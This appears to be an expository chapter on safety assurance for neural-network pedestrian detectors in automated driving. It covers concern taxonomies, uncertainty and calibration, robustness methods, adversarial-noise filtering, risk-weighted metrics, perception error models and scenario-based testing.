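The project calls the underlying weaknesses "safety concerns". *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2023) traces how such a concern can lead to an accident. A brittle network can miss a stop sign if someone sticks a certain printed pattern up at the intersection, and the car may then drive on. The network could also miss the sign because its training data contained no signs of this type. A remedy against stickers would not help with that, so the engineers sort failures by cause.

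Hüger divides the concerns into three classes, which relate to the data, the network's characteristics and the metrics.

Test images may be too similar to training images. Suppose a team records video at thirty frames a second and randomly assigns 80 percent of the frames to training and the rest to testing. About 96 percent of the test frames then have a neighbour in the training set, recorded a thirtieth of a second earlier or later. The detector gets a good score because it was trained on nearly identical images of the same people. The usual remedy is to split the data by place, as in the Cityscapes dataset, where all images from a city go into the same part.

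One concern is that the network's confidence can be unreliable. A detector calculates a raw score z and converts it to a confidence, for instance with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A score of 2 gives 88 percent and a score of 20 gives almost 100 percent. In many networks, the raw score can keep growing as the input moves further from the training data, so the confidence can be highest for images unlike anything in that data.

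The third class concerns metrics that ignore safety. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car travelling at 30 km/h, where common metrics count a missed pedestrian 500 metres away the same as one directly in front.

Three papers from 2020 supplied the original concerns. Willers and colleagues at Bosch listed nine. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, by Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, listed five "insufficiencies": a lack of generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. *Structuring the Safety Argumentation for Deep Neural Network Based Perception*, by Schwalbe, Knie and colleagues, named four, including "incorrect internal logic". The lists only partly overlap. The Bosch list, for example, omits efficiency, although a network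 that needs too much computing power may leave no capacity in the car for a backup network.

Sämann and colleagues claim, without proof, that their five categories cover the insufficiencies comprehensively. Three years later, Abrecht and colleagues, also from Bosch, expanded the nine concerns to fourteen. They kept six, divided one into four, reworked two others and added two new ones. The first new concern is that decisions made while building the network, such as the choice of loss function, can have harmful side effects. The second is that what developers intend, what they specify and what the network does can all differ. These changes came from discussions with engineers, so the list records what experienced people have noticed so far, and an assessor cannot use it to rule out further concerns.

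### Children at dusk

An average can hide a weak group, as in the earlier example of the half-hidden children, and it can also hide the repair. Suppose a detector has a recall (the share of pedestrians it finds) of 98 percent overall but only 80 percent for children at dusk, who make up 1 percent of the test set. The overall recall R is the average over all groups, weighted by each group's share w of the test set:

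R = Σ w · r

Here r is the recall for the group. If overall recall is 98 percent, recall for everyone else must be about 98.2 percent. If engineers raise recall for the children to the same level, the detector misses about 18 in every 1,000 children instead of 200, but overall recall rises by only 0.18 percentage points.

With 10,000 pedestrians in the test set, the random error of the overall recall is about 0.14 percentage points, so a team that tested the old and new versions on separate sets could easily mistake an improvement in detecting children for chance. If the team measured children separately, it would see misses fall from 20 to about 2 among 100 children. Overall recall can also rise when the network gets worse at detecting children. This happens, for example, if a new version finds 0.3 percentage points more of the other pedestrians but 10 points fewer of the children.

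Abrecht and colleagues recommend evaluating a detector separately on different slices of the data. Willers and colleagues suggest attaching detailed descriptions to the images so that software can search the results for systematic weaknesses. They also suggest examining correct detections with high uncertainty, because the network may have been right by chance.

With a good list of attributes, this search is easy to automate, but it flags many groups that are not real weaknesses. In the earlier example, ten attributes with five values each give 131,250 possible groups defined by four attribute values. If 10,000 pedestrians are spread evenly, each group contains about 16 of them. Even a detector that has no weak group and misses 2 percent of pedestrians at random will miss at least two pedestrians in about 5,200 of these groups, so its recall in those groups will be 87.5 percent or less. The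 team has to test the suspicious groups again on new images, and most will turn out to be harmless.

Automatic clustering can find groups for which nobody has defined an attribute. An inner layer of the network represents each person in the test set as a list of perhaps several hundred numbers. A standard algorithm groups people whose lists are similar, and the team calculates the recall for each group. An engineer then looks at the images in the groups with the lowest recall and tries to work out what they have in common. The engineer could discover, for example, that the detector often misses people carrying umbrellas, even if umbrellas do not appear in the specification.

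Clustering can also miss weaknesses because the lists of numbers come from the network under test. If the network represents a person under an umbrella much like an empty café parasol, these people may be scattered across many groups. The people in a bad group may also share nothing that a human can name. Willers and colleagues point out that networks work with pixel patterns, so their weaknesses need not make sense to people. Without a name for the weakness, engineers can hardly tell a recording crew what to film, although they can search existing recordings for similar images.

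After retraining the detector on more images of children at dusk, the team needs new test images of such scenes. If the team keeps adjusting the network until it scores well enough on the old test images, it has in effect trained on those images too.

### Running the same image through a changed network

The project developed and evaluated about 80 remedies and analysis methods. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for data, training, and verification and validation. The Lamarr Institute's *The path to secure AI* describes the weaknesses that such methods address, from poor generalisation to manipulated inputs. Many of the methods came from general machine learning research, so a team that wants to use them for a car has to find out whether they work for pedestrians in traffic.

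Monte Carlo dropout addresses unreliable confidence. In ordinary dropout, the computer switches off a random selection of the network's neurons at each training step, which keeps the network from depending too much on any one of them. After training, all neurons normally stay on. In Monte Carlo dropout, engineers keep switching neurons off at random, run the same image through the network T times and compare the results. This approximates averaging over many networks with different weights. If pₜ is the confidence in run t, the average p̄ and the spread s are

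p̄ = (1/T) · Σ pₜ

s = √[(1/T) · Σ (pₜ − p̄)²]

Suppose five runs give one pedestrian confidences of 0.91, 0.88, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.89. The average is 0.90 and the spread is 0.01. Another pedestrian gets 0.95, 0.30, 0.85, 0.15 and 0.75, for an average of 0.60 and a spread of 0.32. Both averages are above a threshold of 0.5, but the second detection depends heavily on which neurons happen to be on. Developers can collect more images like the second one before release, and a large spread can also trigger a warning while the car is driving.

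To judge the confidence values, engineers measure calibration. A detector is well calibrated if, for example, 90 percent of its detections with a confidence of 0.9 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts N detections into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b. Willers and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the number of bins. Suppose half the detections have a confidence of 0.85 and are correct 95 percent of the time, while the other half have a confidence of 0.95 and are correct 85 percent of the time. In a single bin, confidence and accuracy both average 0.90, so the error is zero even though the more confident detections are less reliable. With two bins, one for each half, the error is 10 percentage points.

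Monte Carlo dropout has no clear lead in comparisons of uncertainty methods. In 2020, Henne, Schwaiger and Roscher compared several methods on three image datasets by how many errors remained among the confident predictions, a more useful measure for a car because it acts on those predictions. They singled out deep ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks, and learned confidence, in which the network learns to estimate its own reliability. *Benchmarking framerate of uncertainty estimation methods for object detction* (2025), from a project supported by the Austrian funding programme netidee, compared four ways of estimating a detector's uncertainty on six datasets with eight metrics, and the simplest did best.

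Repeated runs are also slow. At thirty images a second, twenty runs per image require 600 network runs a second. A more serious limitation for safety is that the method measures only how much the runs disagree. If none of the twenty runs detects a pedestrian in a dark coat, the spread is zero. All the runs use weights from the same training, so they can miss the same objects.

Aravantinos and Schlicht observed in 2020 that researchers often justify work on uncertainty by citing its use in safety but seldom explain the connection. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) still finds little use of methods for quantifying uncertainty in safety-critical applications, partly because their quality is hard to evaluate. A label shows whether an image contains a pedestrian, but not how uncertain a good detector should have been.

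### Training on damaged images

*AugMix* (Hendrycks et al., 2019) addresses brittleness, starting from the observation that networks can memorise the particular distortions they see in training. A network trained on one type of blur may still fail on another. Adding more distortions to the same image does not solve this, because the image soon looks like nothing a camera would record.

AugMix instead applies several short, random chains of simple operations to copies of the image, such as a slight rotation followed by a change in contrast. It then blends the results with each other and with the original. The blend is varied but still recognisable. The computer makes two such blends of each training image and adds a term to the loss that penalises the network for giving different answers to the three versions:

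L = ℓ(p₀, y) + λ · JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

The first term is the usual loss for the original image. The vectors p₀, p₁ and p₂ contain the probabilities that the network assigns to each category for the original and the two blends. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far these three vectors are from their average and is zero if they are all the same. The factor λ sets how much this divergence counts in the total loss.

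AugMix reduced the error on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs from 28.4 to 12.4 percent, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, from 54.3 to 37.8 percent. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a measure of how unstable the network's answers are under small changes to the image fell from 57.2 to 37.4 percent. Hüger presents AugMix as a method that needs little data, and describes an evaluation on 14 "real-world" corruptions that the network had not seen in training.

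These tests required the network to name the main object in a photograph, but a pedestrian detector also has to find small figures in a crowded street. An average over corruptions can also hide a weak condition. If the error rises by 20 points in fog but falls by about 19 points for each of 13 other equally weighted corruptions, the average error still falls by 16 points. The benefit also tends to shrink for corruptions that are very different from those in the usual benchmarks. The team therefore needs results for each condition in its own driving domain, with real fog and real rain on the lens.

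The published figures come from 2019 networks. Larger networks trained on more data often handle corrupted images better even without AugMix, so a team cannot assume that it would still remove half the errors of a detector built in 2026.

### Filtering out adversarial noise

Some image changes are deliberate attacks. An attacker can use the calculation that adjusts the weights in training to find out how to change each pixel so that the loss rises. The simplest attack shifts every pixel by a small amount ε:

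x′ = x + ε · sign(∂ℓ/∂x)

If ε is small enough, a person sees no difference between x and x′, but the network may no longer find the pedestrian.

Kapoor, Bär and colleagues (2020), in *From a Fourier-Domain Perspective on Adversarial Examples to a Wiener Filter Defense*, looked for this noise in the frequencies of the image. A Fourier transform breaks an image down into wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness to fine detail. The noise leaves clear traces there, which Hüger shows averaged over 2,975 images. The traces depend strongly on the network's architecture but hardly at all on the image or the type of attack. Engineers can therefore calculate a filter in advance from examples and apply it to every new image before the network processes it. In its standard form, a Wiener filter multiplies each frequency by

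W = S / (S + N)

where S is the usual strength (power) of real image content at that frequency and N that of the noise. If S is 9 and N is 1, the filter keeps 90 percent of the amplitude. If S is 1 and N is 3, it keeps only 25 percent.

In the second case, the filter also removes three quarters of the real detail at that frequency. A pedestrian 50 metres away consists largely of fine detail, so the team has to check whether the filter makes distant people harder to detect in unattacked images. It also has to test attacks designed to defeat the filter. The filter is a fixed calculation, so an attacker who knows it can account for it when choosing which pixels to change. Willers and colleagues list several earlier defences that other researchers soon defeated, including one that removed noise by JPEG compression.

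Attacks that change individual pixels may not be the main threat, because the attacker needs access to the image data inside the car. Willers and colleagues consider this so hard to do on a large scale that a team can probably neglect it. They worry more about stickers and printed patterns in the street, which affect every car that passes. The consistent traces that Kapoor and colleagues found come from noise spread over a whole image, so a team cannot assume that a filter against such noise would also remove a printed pattern of a few hundred pixels.

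### Heads without people

Some methods inspect what a network has learned. A heat map, for example, marks the parts of an image that influenced the output. Sämann and colleagues suggest that heat maps could reveal a person detector's reliance on only one part of the body. If this part were the legs, the detector would probably miss people standing behind parked cars. But an expert usually has to examine heat maps one by one, and Willers and colleagues note that someone also has to show that such explanations are trustworthy.

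Schwalbe describes a method that software can apply to many images. It checks a logical rule, such as "where there is a head, there is a person". Engineers first label heads in a set of images. They then train a small additional model that uses the activity of the network's inner layers to mark the pixels that belong to a head. The network itself does not change. On new images, software compares the marked heads with the people in the network's output. One way to express how well a pixel satisfies the rule is

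F = 1 − h · (1 − q)

where h is the confidence that the pixel shows a head and q the confidence that it shows a person. With h = 0.9 and q = 0.2, F is only 0.28. The network has picked up the head but failed to report the person. Such a contradiction points to a fault in the later layers, and finding it requires no labels on the new images, so a team can run this check on far more images than it could afford to label.

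The rule is least informative about the worst misses, where the network detects neither the head nor the person. With h = 0.05 and q = 0.02, for example, F is 0.95 and the rule appears to hold. In an invented example, a detector misses 200 of 10,000 people, and the additional model finds heads on 120 of them. The check flags these 120 but not the other 80. It also flags shop-window dummies and faces on posters, so the number of contradictions is not a miss rate.

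Feifel builds interpretable concepts into the pedestrian detector itself, so engineers do not have to reconstruct them afterwards. This makes errors easier to analyse, but measuring how often they occur still requires test data.

### Building in physics and traffic rules

KI Wissen, a sister project of KI Absicherung, worked on building knowledge about traffic and physics into neural networks. A network normally has to learn from examples that adults are not four metres tall. Sämann and colleagues consider a detection implausible if, for example, the object has an impossible size or is somewhere that physical laws rule out.

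Engineers can add a rule to the training or apply it to the output. In training, they add a penalty V for breaking the rule to the usual loss:

L = L_data + λ · V

One of Schwalbe's examples is a hierarchy in which every person is also a movable object. If a network outputs 0.7 for "person" but only 0.4 for "movable object", the two values contradict each other, and V could be their difference, 0.3. Training then lowers the number of contradictions, but the network may still produce them on new images.

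A check on the output enforces the rule every time. For example, the height of an object follows from its height in the image and its distance:

H = Z · b / f

Here Z is the distance in metres, b the height of the box in pixels and f the camera's focal length, also in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 200 pixels high at a distance of 40 metres corresponds to a figure 4 metres tall. The figure is probably a person on a billboard, and the car should not brake for it.

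A height limit for filtering pedestrian detections has to allow for unusual cases. An adult carrying a child on their shoulders can reach a combined height of 2.5 metres, and a strict limit of 2.2 metres would discard the detection of both. Traffic rules are even riskier as a filter. Pedestrians are not allowed to walk on a motorway, but a driver whose car has broken down might be standing there, and a detector that treats this as impossible would be dangerous. Knowledge of what people are allowed to do can help predict their behaviour, but it must not override evidence that someone is there.

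Most plausibility rules also need a detection to check, so they remove false alarms more easily than they reveal misses. Rules about time are an exception. Willers and colleagues note that a pedestrian is unlikely to disappear within a few milliseconds. If the detector finds her in one frame but not in the next, software can keep her in the description of the surroundings. This doesn't help if the detector has not found her in any frame.

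### Remedies that affect each other

Engineers usually test a remedy on its own, but a car needs several at once, and a remedy for one concern can make another worse. Abrecht and colleagues warn that adversarial training, in which the network is trained on images altered to fool it, can lower performance on normal images or make the network less robust to some kinds of corruption.

Compression, which makes a network small and fast enough for a car's computer, has had mixed effects. *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs* (2024) examined pruning, which removes connections from a trained network. In image classification, pruning improved accuracy, calibration and robustness to corruption together. Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, more cautiously note that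 compression may affect robustness and want developers to check for this during validation. *Joint Optimization for DNN Model Compression and Corruption Robustness* trains a network for compression and robustness at once. This avoids repairing one property after damaging the other, but it covers only two of the many properties that matter.

With 80 methods there are 3,160 possible pairs, and a team would have to train each pair more than once, because two networks with the same design and data can reach the same score and still fail on different people. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, a 2025 analysis of 44 networks, uses eleven training runs for each of four backbones, the part of a detector that extracts features from the image, and sorts errors by fixed rules so that developers can see which kind has changed. Eleven runs for each of the 3,160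 pairs would mean training 34,760 networks. In practice, a team can test only the few combinations it plans to use, and it has to repeat the measurements on the final network because any further training changes the weights.

### What a better score is worth

Even a remedy with no side effects leaves open how many fewer pedestrians the car will miss. Suppose 2 percent of encounters happen in bad conditions such as fog, where the detector misses 10 percent of people, while in good conditions it misses 0.1 percent. The overall miss rate is

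m = 0.98 · 0.001 + 0.02 · 0.10 ≈ 0.0030

If a remedy halves the miss rate in bad conditions, the overall miss rate falls by a third, to 0.20 percent. If it also raises the miss rate in good conditions from 0.1 to 0.3 percent, the overall rate rises to 0.39 percent. The detector then misses about a third more people than it did before the remedy, although it is twice as good by the robustness metric.

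Like a combinatorial test, a benchmark with 14 equally weighted corruptions doesn't show how common each condition is on the road. It also counts every miss equally.

According to Fraunhofer, current detectors and evaluation methods do not meet usual safety expectations, such as finding more than 99 percent of pedestrians. Even a miss rate of 1 percent would have to fall by a factor of five million to reach the earlier example of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per encounter. Later frames and other sensors have to provide most of this reduction, and a robustness score for single images does not show how much they will contribute.

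Willers and colleagues leave open when a team has done enough about a particular concern. Many methods produce a number, but often no calculation gives the value at which the network becomes safe. They hope that experience and standards will eventually supply such thresholds. Until then, a developer can show that a calibration error has fallen from 10 to 3 percentage points, but must judge whether 3 is low enough.

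## Relating perception errors to collisions

Suppose a car is driving at 50 km/h and its detector processes thirty frames per second. If the detector misses a pedestrian 80 metres ahead in one frame, the miss is harmless. If she instead steps out 15 metres ahead and the detector finds her at once, the car takes half a second to react, brakes at 8 m/s² and hits her at about 29 km/h. If the detector misses her for a full second, the car hits her at 50 km/h, which is much more likely to kill her. A miss rate for single images does not distinguish thirty harmless misses from one pedestrian who remained undetected for a second.

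### How long a miss lasts

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 5 percent of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing her in ten consecutive frames would be 0.05¹⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. If every miss lasted for all ten frames, the probability would be 5 percent. The same miss rate per frame can therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of about 500 billion.

The truth lies somewhere in between. Camera noise changes from frame to frame, but a dark coat stays dark. The simplest way to describe this is with a second number, q, the probability that the detector misses her again after missing her in the previous frame. With a miss rate m per frame, the probability of n misses in a row is

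P(n) = m · qⁿ⁻¹

| Probability q that a miss continues | Ten misses in a row, with m = 5% |
|---|---|
| 5% (independent frames) | about 10⁻¹³ |
| 50% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 90% | about 1 in 50 |
| 100% (every miss lasts) | 1 in 20 |

Even an accurate value for q can be misleading, because it is an average over all pedestrians. Suppose the detector never detects 1 percent of people, perhaps because of their clothing, and misses everyone else at random in about 4 percent of frames. The overall miss rate is again 5 percent, and 23 percent of misses continue into the next frame. The formula then gives a probability of about one in ten million for ten misses in a row. The actual probability is one in a hundred, because the detector misses the first group in every frame.

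A team can avoid the formula by counting long misses directly, but this requires labelled video instead of single images. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in a million for ten frames in a row would require about three million labelled sequences without such a miss. How strongly errors persist from frame to frame in real traffic is still unknown for each detector, and may differ between fog, darkness and unusual clothing.

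### Weighting misses by danger

Giving more weight to the people the car might hit can bring a detector's score closer to the risk. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), first presented at a conference in 2020, proposes a metric that counts an object as critical if it is closer than a safety distance. The distance comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas that assume the worst about the car's reaction. If a car travelling at 50 km/h accelerates at 3 m/s² during its half-second response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs about 37 metres to stop for a stationary pedestrian, compared with 19 metres under the assumptions used above. The metric predicts where each object will be, checks the distance at every time step and estimates how severe a collision would be, distinguishing between head-on, rear-end, side-on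 and diagonal impacts.

Distance alone can identify the wrong person as most at risk. Suppose one pedestrian is standing 10 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side of the car's path, and another is 40 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side, walking towards the path at 1.5 m/s. If nobody changes speed or direction, the car passes the first at a distance of 4 metres. After 2.9 seconds, the middle of the car comes within 0.7 metres of the second, so the car hits her. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) therefore bases its weights on an object's current distance from the car, the closest they would get to each other, and the time until then. It calculates these for both real objects and those the detector reports, so a false alarm in the car's path can count for more than one beside the road.

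This calculation assumes that people will not change their speed or direction, so a child standing at the kerb is not on a collision course until she runs. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues, 2024) instead uses reachable sets, which contain every position that the car or the pedestrian could reach by a given time, however unlikely. The time to collision is the time until the two sets first overlap. If a child standing two metres from the car's lane can accelerate at 2 m/s², her set reaches the lane after 1.4 seconds.

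At walking pace, the car's own reachable set is so small that someone right beside it may not appear to be in danger. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore combine the time to collision t with the distance d:

κ = (2 · [1 − t²/t_max²] + [1 − d²/d_max²]) / 3

The weight κ is 1 for the most endangered pedestrian and 0 for one at or beyond the limits for both time to collision and distance. With limits of 5 seconds and 50 metres, chosen here for illustration, a pedestrian one second and 15 metres away gets a weight of 0.94, and one three seconds and 40 metres away gets 0.55. Time to collision counts twice as much as distance because the researchers consider it the better measure of risk.

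They used this weight to train two pedestrian detectors on nuScenes, a public set of street recordings from Boston and Singapore. The new loss function penalises errors more when they concern an endangered pedestrian. The researchers report that both detectors then missed fewer people in the danger zone and performed about as well as before outside it. The detectors' original average precision was modest, at 0.31 and 0.48 out of 1, so a stronger detector might gain less.

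The formula also adds little to the loss for people whom the network barely detects, which is a weakness. For a pedestrian with κ = 1, it multiplies the usual loss by 1/(1 − p), where p is the network's confidence that the pedestrian is there. At a confidence of 0.9, the loss increases tenfold, but at 0.1 it rises by only 11 percent. The usual loss already puts most weight on low-confidence cases.

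*EPSM* (2025) also combines the time to collision with the severity of a possible crash. Unlike the 2020 metric, it leaves out the tracker, the software that links detections over time, because tracking results depend heavily on the detections. This simplifies the metric, but whether a three-frame gap in detections affects the car depends on the tracker. These metrics can show which of two detectors is probably less dangerous, but not how many collisions per kilometre to expect, because the weights are matters of judgment and a safe reaction also depends on how the car plans and brakes.

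### From a crash rate to a miss rate

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, illustrate the gap with two claims from an earlier safety case template. The first is that a car has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and the second is that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of images that contain them. The template does not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. Their own template, developed at the University of Waterloo with the supplier DENSO, connects the two by calculation.

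Engineers first list the hazardous situations in which misses could cause a crash. For each one, they multiply three probabilities:

r = e · m · c

Here e is the probability that the situation occurs, m is the probability that the detector then produces a dangerous series of misses, and c is the probability that such a series ends in a crash. The sum of r over all situations, plus an allowance for unlisted situations, must stay within perception's share of the tolerable crash rate. To estimate this allowance, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from an American list of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4 percent of reported light-vehicle crashes. This assumes that automated cars crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers, which may be wrong for a car that fails to detect someone in plain view.

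Salay and colleagues analysed an automated car approaching a stopped car at 40 km/h. Its lidar detector processes ten frames a second, and its tracker drops an object after nine consecutive misses. Once the tracker drops the stopped car, the automated car accelerates as if the road were clear. Using physics and simulation, the researchers found that in the worst case 0.48 seconds without braking, or five frames, is enough to cause a crash. The detector must therefore miss the stopped car at least 14 times for a crash to occur, nine for the tracker to drop it and five more while the automated car is not braking.

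A comfortable stop from 40 km/h takes 55 frames. If misses are independent and the detector misses the car with probability p per frame, the probability of at least 14 misses is

m = Σ C(55, l) · pˡ · (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, for l from 14 to 55

The researchers measured p on the KITTI recordings, separately for ordinary and crowded scenes. To allow for chance, they used the upper limit of a 99 percent confidence interval.

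| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper limit used | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |

The probability is at most 10⁻⁴ per approach when weighted by how common the two kinds of scene are. Salay and colleagues assume that the car has to stop behind another car every 500 metres and that 14 misses always end in a crash, which gives an upper limit of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ crashes per frame. The car processes about 900 frames per kilometre, so this limit equals about one crash per 5,000 kilometres. The real rate could be much lower, because 14 scattered misses are often harmless.

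Crowded scenes account for almost nine tenths of the limit because only 67 test images showed them, even though the detector performed slightly better there. If the researchers had tested 1,479 crowded images and measured the same 4.5 percent, the overall limit would have been about nine times lower with the same detector. They could not have learned from a conventional score that testing more images of crowded streets was the easiest way to lower the limit.

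The result assumes that misses are independent, which Salay and colleagues consider appropriate for typical cars but not for unusual ones. If the detector fails to recognise an unusual car in one frame, it will probably fail in every later frame. If one stopped car in 1,000 were like this, these cars alone would add 10⁻³ to the probability per approach, ten times the limit for all the others. Salay and colleagues propose separate formulas for typical and unusual cars, but a team would still need to know how common the unusual ones are.

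The template makes it easier to replace a detector, because only the measured miss rates change, while the structure and the situations stay the same. For pedestrians between parked vans, the team would have to repeat the physical analysis. A person who steps out 15 metres ahead leaves no time for 55 frames, and the tracker has no earlier detections of that person to use.

### Feeding errors into simulated driving

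A perception error model calculates what the car would perceive in a simulated scene, including the mistakes, without simulating the sensors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

W̃ = W + E

W is the true list of objects around the car, E is the set of errors, and W̃ is the list that the planning software receives. The simulator moves a pedestrian in W, the error model removes her from the list or changes her position, and the planner reacts to W̃. This takes far less computing than rendering every camera image and running the network on it. The method does not work for an end-to-end network that produces no list of objects.

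Their first version, in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), used errors they had specified by hand. For the later one, they ran the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, on the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes and compared its output with the labels. They divided the surroundings into sectors of 30 degrees and rings 10 metres wide, and distinguished four levels of visibility. For each combination of sector, ring and visibility, a Markov chain determines whether the software detects an object, so the probability of a miss depends on whether it missed the object in the previous step, as q does above. If it detects the object, the model adds a random error to the object's position. Where a combination has little data, the model draws on neighbouring ones.

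The researchers built one model for a camera, one for a lidar, and one for camera, lidar and radar together. They tested each model 500 times in three situations with Apollo's planner. The table shows how often the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or vehicle ahead, which they consider as severe as a collision.

| Situation | Camera | Lidar | All sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses in front of the car | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
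| Slow vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first situation, the camera version detected the pedestrian about as often as the others did. It failed because it put her in the wrong place, so the planner did not recognise that she was in the way. The detection rate did not reflect these errors because a detection could lie up to 10 metres from the real object and still count as a match. The third situation was safer than the first because the slow vehicle ahead made the car drive more slowly. A perception score would not have shown either effect.

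By the rule of three, 500 runs without a close call show only that such calls occur in fewer than 0.6 percent of runs. More runs would be easy to add, but they would only make the estimate for the error model more precise and would not test the real car. nuScenes has labels twice a second for 20 seconds per scene, about 40,000 labelled moments in total. If the software misses a pedestrian once in a million encounters, the data are unlikely to include such a miss. At 50 km/h, the car also travels about 7 metres between two labels. The error model produces no false alarms, because it only alters objects that exist.

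Piazzoni and colleagues accept an error model as valid only if the car behaves the same with the model as with its real perception. Checking this requires physical tests. Comparing the size and distribution of the errors is easier, but they consider it less effective.

### Testing the whole car by scenario

The consortia have mostly approached the problem from the vehicle's side, by testing how the complete car behaves in defined traffic situations. Ničković (2026), in *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic*, traces this method to PEGASUS, the first of the German projects. Engineers describe scenarios on four levels, here for the pedestrian between the vans:

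| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Functional | A pedestrian steps out from between parked vans in front of the car |
| Abstract | The same event in a form that software can read, with defined terms |
| Logical | Car at 30 to 50 km/h, pedestrian at 1 to 3 m/s, 10 to 40 metres apart |
| Concrete | Car at 45 km/h, pedestrian at 1.4 m/s, 18 metres apart |

PEGASUS divided scenarios into six layers so that engineers could vary one without rewriting the rest. The first layer contains the road, the second its signs and barriers, and the third temporary changes such as roadworks. The fourth contains moving objects, the fifth weather and light, and the sixth digital information such as radio messages. These layers describe the world around the car but not the detector's output, so a test provides information about perception only if the car uses real sensors, simulated ones or an error model.

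ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* says PEGASUS aimed to find critical scenarios and turn them into generally applicable test cases. The project looked for these scenarios mainly in data. *VVMethoden*, dSPACE's report on its part in the VVM project, says VVM added analytical methods for urban intersections. There, cars, cyclists and pedestrians arrive from several directions, and recordings may not contain the dangerous combinations.

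VVM's engineers analysed what makes traffic situations critical, defining criticality as the combined risk to the people involved if the situation continues. They looked for recurring factors, worked out why these increase the risk, and used the results to derive test scenarios and rules for how the car should behave. For example, a parked van can hide a pedestrian until the car has little time to brake. The team can test this scenario and require the car to slow down beside parked vans. Slowing down also gives the car's detector more frames in which to find the pedestrian.

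Much of the VVM partners' work concerned the simulations themselves. dSPACE defined interfaces for sensor simulation and helped develop ways to validate models of sensors and surroundings. TU Darmstadt's *Verification and Validation Methods for Automated Vehicles of Level 4 and 5* lists requirements for urban sensor models among its tasks, along with reducing the amount of data cars must record.

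The European project SUNRISE concentrated on connecting the validation steps. A tester describes the driving domain and the required behaviour, and software searches several scenario databases through a single point of access. It then assigns each scenario to a simulator, a test track or a mixture of the two. According to CORDIS, the final framework covers scenarios, test environments, the safety argument, monitoring in service and audits. These match the parts of the New Assessment/Test Method (NATM), which a United Nations body developed for approving automated vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *SUNRISE Safety Assurance Framework Handbook* (2025) reports that a type approval authority has successfully demonstrated the framework, though this did not amount to approving a vehicle based on it.

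*Demonstrating a Scenario-Based Safety Assurance Framework in Practice* (2025), by researchers at the Swedish institute RISE, describes one of these demonstrations, in which an automated truck had to reverse its trailer into a loading dock. The researchers recorded a full-size truck to define the scenario, then ran the tests in simulation and with a 1:14 scale model. The truck docked precisely in all 50 simulated runs and all 10 model runs from the same starting position. They also tested other starting positions, with 200 scenarios in simulation and 17 with the model, and the truck occasionally left its safety zone because it misjudged its position.

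The researchers had no scenario database available, so they used a substitute. They had also planned a perception indicator covering obstacles and difficult light, but they used it only to check which test environments would be suitable, not to measure whether the truck detected anything. They list further gaps, including acceptance thresholds, a comparison with human drivers, and a way to combine the separate results into a complete safety argument. They present the work as a test of the process, and it shows that a team can trace a requirement through to a test result, but not how a missed pedestrian would affect the outcome.

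AITHENA, which aimed to make the car's decisions understandable, addresses a different weakness of such tests. If a car stops in front of a dummy, an observer can't tell from outside whether it detected the dummy or braked for a shadow behind it, and a car that stopped for the wrong reason might not stop the next time. A reliable explanation of the decision could distinguish the two cases. The explanation would need its own validation, since a plausible but false one would make a lucky stop look like evidence of safety.

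### How often each scenario occurs

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that current scenario tests give no reliable answer to when a team may stop testing, or how much risk remains when it does. They define the quantity that a team would need as the probability of failure in a randomly chosen scenario:

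θ = Σ I(x) · P(x)

Here x is a concrete scenario, I(x) is 1 if the car fails in x and 0 otherwise, and P(x) is the probability that x occurs in real traffic. For continuous quantities such as speed, the sum becomes an integral. Testing can establish I(x) for many scenarios but not P(x), which must be obtained from another source.

The frequencies matter even within one logical scenario. Suppose the car hits the pedestrian whenever she steps out less than 12 metres ahead and avoids her otherwise. If testers spread their tests evenly between 10 and 40 metres, the car fails in about 7 percent of them. The failure rate on the road, however, is the share of real pedestrians in this situation who step out closer than 12 metres. That share could be 1 percent or 20 percent, and the test results would be the same.

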